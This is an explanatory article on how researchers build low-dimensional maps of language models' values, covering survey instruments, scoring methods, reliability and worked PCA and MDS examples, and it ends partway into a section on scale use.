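# Mapping and comparing the values of language models with low-dimensional embeddings of their answers

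## What is a map of language models' values?

A map of language models' values is a scatter plot in which each dot represents a model, and the distance between dots represents how differently the models answer questions about what is good, right or important. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. To make the map, researchers ask many models the same questions, convert the answers into numbers and reduce each model's numbers to a position on the plot. Dots that are close together should represent models with similar values.

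People map the values of large language models (LLMs) because users now ask them questions that have no purely factual answer. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives legal analysis and tutoring as examples of work that calls for judgement. Developers try to train acceptable values into their models, but *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the outcome may vary with the people who rated the training answers and with the language of the conversation. A map lets readers see which models resemble one another, which they could not see from a table of a hundred models' answers to several hundred questions, although the table would hold more detail.

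The standard definition of a value comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that hold across situations and guide a person's choices. He adds that values are beliefs tied to emotion, and that each person ranks them by importance. A value question is one whose answer depends on what the answerer thinks is good, right or important, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A model's value profile is the set of numbers that summarises its answers to many value questions.

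The word "value" means less for a language model than it did for Schwartz, because a model's answer to a questionnaire is not evidence of emotion or of a goal that the model pursues. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a stable structure of preferences behind its judgements, and acknowledge that researchers infer this structure from behaviour. *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models* uses the more cautious term "values-like" for the profiles of four models. On a map, a value is a regular pattern in answers, and the map can summarise those answers well or badly whether or not the model holds values in some deeper sense.

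### The five steps

To make any such map, researchers first choose questions to ask the models, which some take from surveys of people and others write themselves. The choice of questions limits what the map can show. For example, questions about religion and family will not separate two models that disagree only about taxation.

To collect the answers, the researcher decides what language and wording to use, whether the model picks from fixed options or writes freely, and how many times to ask each question, since a model's answer may change from one run to the next.

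The third step turns answers into numbers. A choice on a scale from 1 to 10 is already a number. Free text needs either a scoring rule or an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers call a vector an embedding when it represents a text or a model and distances between such vectors are meant to reflect how different the texts or models are.

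The fourth step measures how far apart two profiles are. For profiles a and b with n numbers each, a common choice is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

Another common measure uses only the angle between the two vectors and ignores their length. Suppose three models rate the importance of security, pleasure and fairness from 1 to 10, and model A answers (8, 4, 8), model B (6, 6, 8) and model C (4, 2, 4). By straight-line distance, A is closer to B (about 2.8) than to C (6). By angle, A and C are identical, because each of C's ratings is half of A's. C may place less importance on all three values, or it may just avoid high numbers. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, so a researcher who chooses a distance measure is in effect assuming one of them.

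The last step is projection, which reduces vectors with many dimensions to two or three so that they can be drawn on a page. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places points so that their distances match a table of dissimilarities as closely as possible. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to keep each point's near neighbours close to it. All these methods lose some information. For example, four models that are equally different from one another form a triangular pyramid with equal edges, and no flat drawing can keep all six distances equal.

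Changing any of these steps can move the dots even if the models stay the same. Two models may therefore lie far apart because their values differ, or because of the questions, prompts, scoring, distance measure or projection. A pattern that comes from the method rather than the models is an artefact, and most disputes about value maps are about which patterns are artefacts.

### Two maps of human values

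Social scientists had the same difficulty with people. Their two best-known maps are the source of much of the vocabulary and many of the questions used in maps of models.

Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle in this order: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others), tradition (respect for inherited customs), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). Neighbouring values are compatible; for example, pursuing success usually helps a person gain status. Values on opposite sides conflict, so a person who pursues personal success will often have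 less to give to others who need help. Two axes summarise the circle, one running from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence) and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition).

The evidence for the circle came from a scaling method. Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), in *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values*, asked 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany to rate 36 values as guiding principles in their lives. They then used smallest space analysis, a form of MDS that tries to place two values closer together the more strongly their ratings correlate, using only the rank order of the correlations. Seven groups of values emerged in both countries. A follow-up, *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values*, found the same seven in Australia,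 Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States. Much later, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested a finer division into 19 values on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and MDS again reproduced the predicted order. The count has gone from seven to ten to 19, but Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum, so the theory depends on the order of the values, and the number of divisions is largely a matter of convenience.

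Two features of this work are relevant to maps of models. First, the researchers said in advance which items should fall in which region. *The structural organization of human values*, by Bilsky and Janik, describes this as the starting point for MDS in this field. Someone who looks for clusters only after drawing the map has much more freedom to find them. Second, researchers can use the circle to make predictions about variables that weren't used to draw it. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value and least with another, its correlations with the other values should decrease steadily around the circle from the first to the second. Schwartz tested this on more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, who said how far they agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated with universalism and hedonism, and disagreement with tradition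 and conformity, much as he expected.

Each dot in Schwartz's picture is a value, not a person or country. To map populations, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel placed countries on two axes using the World Values Survey (WVS), which has questioned national samples in repeated waves since the early 1980s. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, describe the first axis as running from traditional societies, which stress religion, deference to authority, family ties and national pride, to secular-rational societies, which take the opposite view. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and little tolerance of outsiders, to self-expression values, which favour well-being, tolerance and quality of life.

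Ten survey indicators are enough to build the map. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the variables, lists them with their correlations with the two axes across 65 societies in the surveys of 1990 and 1996:

| Pole of the axis | Position that marks it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | God is very important in one's life | .91 |
| Traditional | Children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination | .88 |
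| Traditional | Abortion is never justifiable | .78 |
| Traditional | Strong sense of national pride | .78 |
| Traditional | More respect for authority would be good | .72 |
| Survival | Economic and physical security come before self-expression and quality of life | .86 |
| Survival | Not very happy | .81 |
| Survival | Homosexuality is never justifiable | .78 |
| Survival | Has not signed a petition and would not | .77 |
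| Survival | One must be very careful about trusting people | .56 |

The method, factor analysis, starts from a table with one row per country, one column per question, and the country's average answer in each cell. It is used to find a few underlying variables, called factors, that account for the correlations between the columns. A procedure called varimax then rotates the two axes so that each question depends, as far as possible, on only one of them. This makes the axes easier to name without changing the distances between countries. A country's position on each axis is a weighted sum of its average answers.

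Some of this picture must come from the choice of questions, because the ten indicators were picked to represent two dimensions that earlier analyses had already found. Those analyses are better evidence for the dimensions, since two factors accounted for over half of the differences between countries on more than twenty variables. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) reports that the same two factors returned when the surveys added 23 countries, and that countries' positions in one wave correlate at .92 and .95 with their positions in the next. A formula based on national income, the make-up of the workforce, years of communist rule and cultural zone also gave good estimates of where countries would fall in the surveys of 1999–2001, including 12 countries that had never taken part before. These were not blind forecasts, because the results were already available, but the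 formula used inputs from earlier years.

The names of the axes are less certain than the positions, because factor analysis produces the coordinates but people choose the labels. The World Values Survey's announcement of its 2023 map, *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), describes the second axis as a measure of how free individuals are from obligations to kin, whereas older accounts describe it as a contrast between security and quality of life.

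Average scores may also be hard to compare. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews studies of a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey. Those studies could not show that a given score meant the same strength of value in every country, and without such evidence, comparing national averages may mean little. The same concern applies to models, as the toy case of A and C suggests.

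### What a dot stands for

Each dot on the Inglehart-Welzel map is the average of a national sample. Italy is near the centre, but Inglehart and Welzel point out that individual Italians can fall anywhere on the map, and they draw an oval in the corner to show the typical spread within a country. Maps of language models vary more in what a dot represents.

Each dot on a map may represent a single answer. Cahyawijaya and colleagues, for example, plot each question-answer pair separately, from 15 models in 25 languages. Each model then appears as many dots, and two of them may lie far apart only because one question was about abortion and the other about national pride. A cluster of thousands of dots can also look well supported even when all of them come from a few models.

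On other maps, each dot represents a whole model. Zhang and colleagues place 106 models among survey respondents, using ten numbers per model, one for each Schwartz value. Averaging a model's answers hides their spread. A model that always answers 5 has the same average as one that answers 1 half the time and 9 the other half. Zhang and colleagues therefore also analyse each model as a distribution of answers over 625 contexts.

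A dot can also stand for one model under one prompt, most often one model in one language (a model-language pair). *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives each pair a profile of 61 numbers, each the average rating that the model gave in that language to political figures who share a certain tag, such as a political position. PCA then reduces the profiles to two dimensions. The plot also marks the average of each model over all languages and of each language over all models. Readers can use such a map to check whether changing the language moves a dot further than changing the model does. A map with one dot per model would not show this, and neither would an unlabelled cloud of answers. The number of dots overstates the number of models compared, since twenty models in ten languages make 200 dots.

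A finding from one type of map need not hold for another. Inglehart and Welzel recall William Robinson's classic warning that a relationship between group averages need not hold among the individuals in the groups. Similarly, an axis that separates the averages of fifty models may not describe how one model's answers shift from prompt to prompt.

### What "learned" can mean

Researchers often call the numbers behind a map "learned", but what those numbers represent depends on which model was trained and on what data. A general encoder is trained on ordinary text to recognize similar passages. Its training ends before anyone asks the models on the map about values, and it doesn't single out values. The encoder may therefore place two answers about the death penalty close together because they share most of their vocabulary, even if one defends it and the other condemns it.

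An encoder trained for values is further trained on answers to value questions and is meant to keep what reflects values and discard wording and style. The main example is UniVaR, by Cahyawijaya and colleagues. Whether it succeeds depends on which answers its developers trained it to treat as alike.

Coordinates can also be learned by fitting them to the data at hand. PCA, factor analysis and UMAP compute positions from the points they display, so adding ten new models can move the old ones. Some methods also use labels showing which model gave each answer. *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models* applied one of these, linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the models. It separated four models sharply. This is good evidence that the four differ consistently in something, but weak evidence that the difference is large, because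 the method maximises separation.

Many maps combine an encoder with a fitted projection. Adding a model to the map doesn't change the vectors that a fixed encoder gives the other models' answers, but refitting the projection may change where those models appear. Inglehart and Welzel could check their fitted axes against new countries and new years. The equivalent check for models is to leave some out, refit the projection and see whether the others stay in place.

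## How are answers turned into numbers, and how steady are the numbers?

Researchers turn a model's answers into numbers in four main ways. They ask the model to rate statements on a scale, have a second model judge which values a free-form answer expresses, pass the answer through a general sentence encoder, or estimate the strength of the model's preferences from a long series of choices. The method determines what a distance on the map means.

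### Ratings on a scale

The simplest method is to give models a questionnaire written for people. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes imaginary people, such as a man to whom it is important to have a good time, and respondents rate how much each one is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the revised version, which has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. The models saw all the items in one prompt and had to reply with numbers only. A value's score was the average of its three ratings minus the model's average rating over all 57 items.

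Under this method, two models are close if they give similar ratings to the same statements. This measure is easy to understand, and researchers can compare a model with people who filled in the same questionnaire. But a rating leaves out the model's reasons, and a model that would otherwise answer "it depends" has to pick a number. The well-known questionnaires are also probably in the models' training data, so a model may just be reproducing a typical set of answers.

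That worry is one reason Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) created new items for *Value Portrait*. They picked 104 real requests for advice or information, in equal numbers from two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum on personal conflicts and the newspaper column Dear Abby. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five contrasting replies to each request, which made 520 items. The team recruited 681 people, and about 46 of them rated each reply by how similar it was to their own thoughts. Participants also filled in the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. An item counts as a measure of a value if people's scores on that value correlate with their ratings of the reply at 0.3 or higher.

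Some of the links are what a reader would expect. One reply advised a letter-writer who was worried about a friend's drug use to involve a trusted adult. Agreement with that advice correlated at 0.53 with conformity and −0.36 with self-direction. Other links are hard to explain. Agreement with a bland reply to "What is love?", which described love as emotional connection and dedication, correlated at 0.33 with power and −0.31 with benevolence.

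It is hard to tell whether such links are real or due to chance. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction turns up by chance about four times in a hundred, and 520 items and ten values give 5,200 correlations to test. About 220 would therefore exceed that threshold even if no item were related to any value. Han and colleagues found 549, far more than chance predicts, but a sizeable minority could still be false. They respond that the pattern follows Schwartz's circle, since two values that correlate with an item in the same direction are on average 1.59 steps apart, against 3.54 steps when the directions differ. This is weaker support than it seems, because the raters' own value scores already correlate in roughly that pattern, so an item that correlates with one value by chance would tend to correlate with neighbouring values too. Checking the links in a second group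 of raters would be a better test.

The team gave the items to 44 models between February and April 2025. Most scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. Small models gave nearly the same score to every value, while larger ones from the same family showed clearer preferences. On a map, the small models would cluster near the centre. This may only be because their answers depend very little on what the items say, but a reader might take it for a shared moderate outlook.

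### Labels from a judge model

Free text is closer to what users see, but someone has to decide which values it expresses. In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) took 2,500 questions from a collection meant to provoke harmful replies, with two model replies to each. They labelled every reply on 58 specific values and merged these into Schwartz's ten. The label is +1 if the reply supports the value, −1 if it goes against it and 0 if there is no clear connection. For example, when asked how much a hitman costs, one model warned that hiring one is illegal, which was labelled +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. Another gave a price range, which was labelled +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security.

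GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, did most of this labelling. It labelled each reply under five different prompts, and the majority label was used, except that three people with master's degrees in psychology revised the labels on which the five runs were least consistent. In a check on 200 replies, GPT-4's consistency across prompts was about 0.72 for the ten values, similar to or higher than the consistency among the three people. Yao and colleagues also trained smaller models to label replies. The best one reproduced 83.2% of the labels, but its accuracy ranged from 63.0% for benevolence to 96.3% for tradition. High accuracy on the rarer values is weak evidence of good labelling, because a model that always answered 0 would also do well on them. A language model's profile is its average label on each value over many replies.

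Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, use a language model to divide free text into separate perceptions, which serve as questionnaire items. The method then scores the values in each perception and combines the scores. It needs no fixed questionnaire, so researchers can measure values in whatever context they care about.

With either version, distance between two models reflects how differently the judge reads their replies. Values missing from the list are not recorded, and the judge's own tendencies affect every score, sometimes by a lot. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, asked four open models to name the top three Schwartz values in each of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China, as six experts had done. Agreement among the experts was only 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha,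 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each model also read the interviews under several prompts, and its agreement with itself ranged from 0.128 for a small DeepSeek model to 0.548 for a Qwen model. All four models named security more often than the experts did. Short chatbot replies may be easier to judge than long interviews, where values are often implicit, but nothing in the study suggests that the tendency to name security would go away.

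Han and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an item's value label may not match the values of people who would give that reply. They showed people 20 items from FULCRA, with 40 raters per item, and asked how likely they would be to reply as the chatbot had. Ratings for 11 items correlated with at least one of the raters' own values, but ratings for only two correlated with the value on the label. In ValueNet, a dataset labelled by human annotators, ratings for one item in 20 correlated with the labelled value.

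These samples are small, and the test may be too strict. A label records what a text seems to promote, which can differ from what the people who agree with it value. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o for power-minded advice to a lonely person, it recommended connections with "influential circles". Almost any judge would label that as power, yet raters' agreement with such replies was a poor indicator of their own interest in power. Their agreement with plain advice to call family, old friends or colleagues correlated with that interest at 0.37. Judge labels can describe what models appear to promote, but they are a poor basis for placing models among people whose positions come from questionnaires, because the two kinds of score may not measure the same thing.

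### Vectors from a general encoder

A third method needs neither a list of values nor a judge. The researcher feeds each answer to a general sentence encoder and compares the resulting vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of vector a. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To compare two models, one can measure the distance between their answers to each question and average these distances. Comparing answers to the same question removes most of the topic's influence.

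Distance now measures how differently the encoder represents two models' texts. This method keeps much more information than the others, including arguments and shades of opinion that no questionnaire covers. But texts also differ for reasons other than values, and shared vocabulary can place opposite views close together, as with the two answers about the death penalty.

Asking more questions may not help, and could make this worse. If one model always writes long bulleted lists and another writes short paragraphs, their vectors differ in the same direction for every answer, so the difference remains when a researcher averages each model's vectors. A difference in values may shift the vectors one way on abortion and another way on taxation, and partly cancel out. The average vector can therefore reflect a model's style more than its opinions. Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained UniVaR, the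 values encoder introduced above, to get around this problem.

### Strengths fitted to choices

The fourth method looks at what a model gives up. The researcher presents two options many times over, in different pairings, and searches for a set of numbers, called utilities, that best reproduces the choices. A common assumption is that the probability of choosing x over y depends only on the difference between their utilities:

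P(x over y) = Φ(uₓ − uᵧ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The chance of choosing x is 50% when the two utilities are equal, about 84% when x's utility is higher by 1, and about 98% when it is higher by 2.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) applied this idea to 1,360 everyday dilemmas from a dataset called DailyDilemmas. Each dilemma offers two actions, each linked to a set of values. For example, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure to honesty, courage, compassion and other values, and silence to independence and privacy. Since each action involves several values, they used TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rate players in team games, and treated each value as a player and each action as a team. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each value's strength and the uncertainty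 of that estimate, and updates both after each dilemma. A value that is usually on the winning side ends up with a high estimate, even if its teammates vary. This gives each model a profile of 301 numbers.

Two models are close on such a map if they would make similar trade-offs. This method reveals priorities that ratings can hide, because a model can rate everything as very important on a questionnaire but can't choose both actions. It can't measure how important a value is to a model in absolute terms, because adding 5 to every utility leaves all the choices the same. It also hides inconsistency, since a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gets roughly equal utilities for all three, as does a model that picks at random. Finally, the values attached to each action come from the dataset, so if a model tells Emma to speak up for a reason that isn't on the list, the method still attributes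 the choice to the listed values.

### Do a model's values hang together?

Schwartz's values summarize people well partly because the scores vary together around the circle, so knowing where a person falls between conservation and openness to change helps predict many of their answers. If a model's scores don't vary together this way, its "conservation" score is just an average of unrelated numbers, and a map that uses it as an axis will suggest connections that don't exist. This matters for existing maps, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues.

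Rozen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and four smaller open models, all from 2023 or 2024. Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. The basic prompt gave only the instructions. The other four asked the model to answer as a person with a given title and surname, as a person of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character the model had invented, or as a person who holds one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. The researchers call the last version a value anchor.

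For each model and prompt, they correlated the 19 value scores over the 300 runs and used MDS to draw the values as points on a plane, as Schwartz and Cieciuch had done for people. They then moved and rotated the model's picture to fit the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances between matching points. A total of 0 would mean that the two pictures are identical. These are the totals when the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, was 0.7:

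| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic details | Invented character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

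Under the basic prompt, the models' answers mostly lack the circular structure found in people's values. GPT-4 also ranked the values very differently from people. It put obedience to rules first and care for those close to oneself 18th, while people put them 16th and first. When the prompt includes a value anchor, the circular structure appears in every model's answers.

Both results need some qualification. Under the basic prompt, all 300 runs ask the same model the same thing, which leaves hardly any variation to correlate. At temperature 0, Gemma 2 27B gave some values the same score every time, and the researchers could not compute correlations at all. People's values correlate because people differ from one another, and 300 copies of one model don't differ in that way. The poor fit may therefore come more from a lack of variation than from a clash of values, although Rozen and colleagues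 also found that models answered inconsistently on items that measure the same value.

The value anchor produces variation by assigning the model a role. When the prompt names one value, the model gives high scores to that value and its neighbours on the circle, and the scores fall steadily towards the opposite side. This is good evidence that models can work out the rest of a person's priorities from a single one. It is much weaker evidence about the answers a model gives without an assigned role, which are the answers most maps use.

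A map with one dot per model also depends on how values correlate across models, for example whether models that score high on tradition also score high on conformity. Researchers can't test this with 300 runs of a single model. The direct test is to correlate the default profiles of many models and see whether Schwartz's circle appears. If it doesn't, the ten scores can still serve as separate measurements, but researchers can't assume that a model's score on one value predicts its score on another, or give the map's axes Schwartz's names without further evidence.

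### How far answers move with the question

The table above shows that changing the prompt can alter the relations between a model's values. It can also alter the scores themselves, sometimes even when the change looks harmless.

Giving a model a role is the most obvious way to change its scores. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o a male or a female persona and compared the results with 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. The male persona raised conformity by 0.51 points and tradition by 0.58. Among real respondents, men and women differed by 0.02 on conformity, and women scored 0.11 higher on tradition. Political personas also exaggerated differences, with left-wing personas scoring 0.74 points higher on hedonism than right-wing ones, compared with 0.03 for people. Asking directly for a value can also misfire. When the prompt told GPT-4o to emphasise benevolence, its benevolence score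 rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. The language of a question may act partly like a role, which is one reason some maps give each model-language pair its own dot.

Technical settings affect some models much more than others. In the earlier version of their paper, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) report that, for prompts with surnames, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved care for close others from third to 13th of the 19 values in Gemini Pro's ranking. In GPT-4's ranking, it stayed near third. They also asked two Llama models the questions one at a time instead of all together. This made no consistent difference to how closely the models' rankings matched the human one, but in some cases it noticeably changed the relations between values. For Llama 3.1 70B with surnames at temperature 0.7, the distance between the model's value relations and the human ones rose from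 0.44 to 0.69.

The order of the answer options can also affect the scores, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Han and colleagues therefore used six prompts, three of which were copies of the others with the options reversed, and averaged the results. This cancels out a preference for the first option, but the average can be misleading. A model that always picks the first of six options scores 1 in the original order and 6 in the reversed order, for an average of 3.5. On the map it looks like a model with moderate views, although its answers had nothing to do with the question. Researchers can catch this by also reporting how much the scores differ between the two orders.

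The form of the answer can also affect the result. Nair and Wang cite *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, by Röttger and colleagues, which found that models respond differently to political questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. In their own experiment, Nair and Wang varied the length of the answer. They tested five families of small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) before and after alignment, the further training that adapts a model to human preferences. Each model first chose between the two actions in every dilemma, and these choices gave the TrueSkill profile described above. It then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma, putting the most important first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it tended to appear.

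The two profiles correlated only weakly, regardless of the number of arguments, and alignment improved the match modestly. Part of the mismatch must come from the scoring, since the short answers were scored with TrueSkill and the long ones with GPT-4o and a rule about the order of the arguments. A model may also open with the argument that is easiest to explain but act on a different one.

This objection doesn't apply to the comparison among long answers, because they are all scored the same way and only the number of arguments changes. Profiles from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with the profile from five. Agreement was lower on a second set of 63 questions about public issues, such as crime and automation, than on the everyday dilemmas. So a map built from short answers might look different if the same models had written essays, and the difference is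 probably greatest on contested political topics. But these were small models, and larger or newer ones may be steadier.

### What averaging can repair

The usual reply is that the average of many answers is stable even though a single answer may not be. Psychologists use the same reasoning when they write several items for each value. Evidence from models also supports it. Rozen and colleagues found that most combinations of model and prompt ranked the 19 values much as people do, with rank correlations often above 0.8, even when the relations between the values looked nothing like the human circle. In the interview study by Kostina and colleagues, combining three models' judgements improved the match with the experts by 8 to 10 points out of 100 on one measure of overlap.

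How many answers are enough depends on how much the models differ from one another. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. If the variance between models is V and the variance within a model from question to question is W, the average of m questions has a reliability of

V / (V + W/m)

Suppose V is 0.04 and W is 0.16. With one question, the ratio is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2, so four-fifths of the variation is noise. The ratio rises to 0.5 with 4 questions, 0.8 with 16, and 0.9 with 36.

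The effect on a map is easy to work out. With one question, two models that have exactly the same underlying score will typically appear about 0.57 apart, and two models picked at random about 0.63 apart. Hardly anyone could tell the two cases apart by eye. With sixteen questions, the distances are about 0.14 and 0.32, and the picture starts to carry information. (These are root-mean-square distances, the square roots of 2W/m and of 2V + 2W/m.)

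This also explains why the high rank correlations are less reassuring than they seem. Almost every model puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so nearly any way of asking will recover that ranking. A map shows how models differ, and if they agree on the broad order, the remaining differences are small. V in the formula is then small, and a researcher needs many more questions to measure it.

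Unreliable scores also weaken correlations between measures. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If short and long answers each had a reliability of 0.5, they would correlate at only about 0.5 even if they reflected identical preferences. This may explain some of the instability that Nair and Wang report. They asked for each long answer ten times at a temperature of 0.9, and for one model, OLMo 7B, the ten versions agreed poorly with one another. They suggest this may be why its long answers matched its short ones weakly.

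The formula assumes that errors are independent across questions. Asking the same question sixteen times violates this assumption, because any error caused by its wording recurs each time. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the questions share. For example, if some models tend to agree with any statement, and agreement always means a higher score, this tendency raises their average by the same amount however many questions there are.

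A bias towards agreeing can even make the measurements look more reliable. If differences in this bias add a variance of 0.04 between models to the 0.04 that comes from their values, the apparent variance in values doubles to 0.08. With sixteen questions, the calculated reliability rises from 0.8 to about 0.89, although half of that variance now comes from the bias. Han and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of items go together, of 0.76 for tradition and up to 0.96 for power. These figures show that models answer the items for each value consistently, but not that the value is the reason for the consistency.

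A panel of judges has the same weakness, because a majority vote preserves a bias that the judges share. In the interview study, all four models named security more often than the experts did. Combining methods with different biases helps more. For example, a tendency to agree raises every rating on a questionnaire but has much less effect when the model must choose between two actions. A difference between models that appears in both kinds of data is therefore less likely to come from that tendency.

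## How does a table of answers become one point per model?

Once the answers are numbers, the researcher has a table with one row per model and one or more columns per question. A row may hold ten numbers or many thousands. PCA and MDS can both reduce each row to two coordinates, and a small example shows how. Suppose four models rate two items about tradition and two about self-direction on a scale from 1 to 10:

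| Model | Tradition 1 | Tradition 2 | Self-direction 1 | Self-direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

A and C favour tradition, while B and D favour self-direction. Each of C's ratings is one point above A's, and each of D's is one point above B's.

### Principal component analysis

PCA first subtracts each column's mean, which is 4 for every column here. A becomes (1, 1, −2, −2), B becomes (−2, −2, 1, 1), C becomes (2, 2, −1, −1) and D becomes (−1, −1, 2, 2).

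PCA then finds the direction along which these rows vary most. A direction is a list of weights, one per column, whose squares add up to 1. A model's position along it is the weighted sum of its centred ratings. To find this direction, PCA multiplies the entries of every pair of columns model by model and adds up the products. The sum is 10 for two items about the same value (and for an item paired with itself) and −8 for items about different values. These sums form a square matrix. Dividing it by the number of models produces the covariance matrix, which gives the same directions.

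An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which its length changes. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variation. In the example, it is (½, ½, −½, −½), with an eigenvalue of 36. On this axis, A and C are at 3, and B and D are at −3. The next eigenvector is (½, ½, ½, ½), with an eigenvalue of 4. On this axis, A and B are at −1, and C and D are at 1. The other two eigenvalues are zero, so two axes reproduce the data exactly.

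The four dots form a rectangle 6 units long and 2 wide. Its long side represents the contrast between tradition and self-direction and accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the variance. The short side accounts for the other 10% and separates models that give higher ratings overall from those that give lower ones.

### Classical multidimensional scaling

Classical MDS needs only the distances between models. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) sets out the procedure. The squared distance between two points x and y is x·x + y·y − 2x·y, where x·y, the dot product, is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The procedure uses this relation to recover the dot products from the distances, and then recovers the points from the dot products.

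The recovery step is double centring. From each squared distance, one subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds back the mean of the whole table and multiplies the result by −½. In matrix form:

S = −½ H D₂ H, with H = I − (1/n) 11ᵀ

D₂ is the table of squared distances, n the number of models, I the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones. In the example every row and column of D₂ has a mean of 20, so a squared distance d² becomes 10 − d²/2. This table shows each squared distance and the dot product that double centring gives:

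| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 → 10 | 36 → −8 | 4 → 8 | 40 → −10 |
| B | 36 → −8 | 0 → 10 | 40 → −10 | 4 → 8 |
| C | 4 → 8 | 40 → −10 | 0 → 10 | 36 → −8 |
| D | 40 → −10 | 4 → 8 | 36 → −8 | 0 → 10 |

Each eigenvector of this new table has one entry per model. Multiplying an eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the models' coordinates on one axis. The largest eigenvalue is again 36, with eigenvector (½, −½, ½, −½), which puts A and C at 3 and B and D at −3. The next eigenvalue is 4, and the result is the same rectangle.

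PCA and classical MDS agree when the distances are straight-line distances between the rows that PCA uses, because the matrix of column products and the matrix of dot products between rows share their non-zero eigenvalues. They can disagree if the researcher rescales the columns for PCA but not for MDS, or measures distance in another way. Some tables of dissimilarities don't fit any set of points in any number of dimensions, and classical MDS then produces negative eigenvalues, which can't be turned into coordinates. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of 20 language editions of Wikipedia, uses a calibrated distance that can fall below zero, so its table isn't valid input for MDS. It instead gives each language a profile of its average distances to all 20 languages, and applies MDS to the straight-line distances between profiles.

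Another version of MDS searches for positions that minimise the raw stress, the sum of (drawn distance − given distance)² over all pairs. Its map may differ from PCA's when two dimensions can't reproduce all the given distances, and more than one map may be best. In any version, the orientation is arbitrary because rotating or mirroring the map doesn't change the distances, so "left" and "up" mean nothing until someone compares the positions with the models' answers.

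### When the first axis is scale use

The short side of the rectangle may reflect only scale use, a respondent's habit of choosing high, low or middle options regardless of the question. The ratings alone can't show whether it does, as in the earlier example of security, pleasure and fairness.

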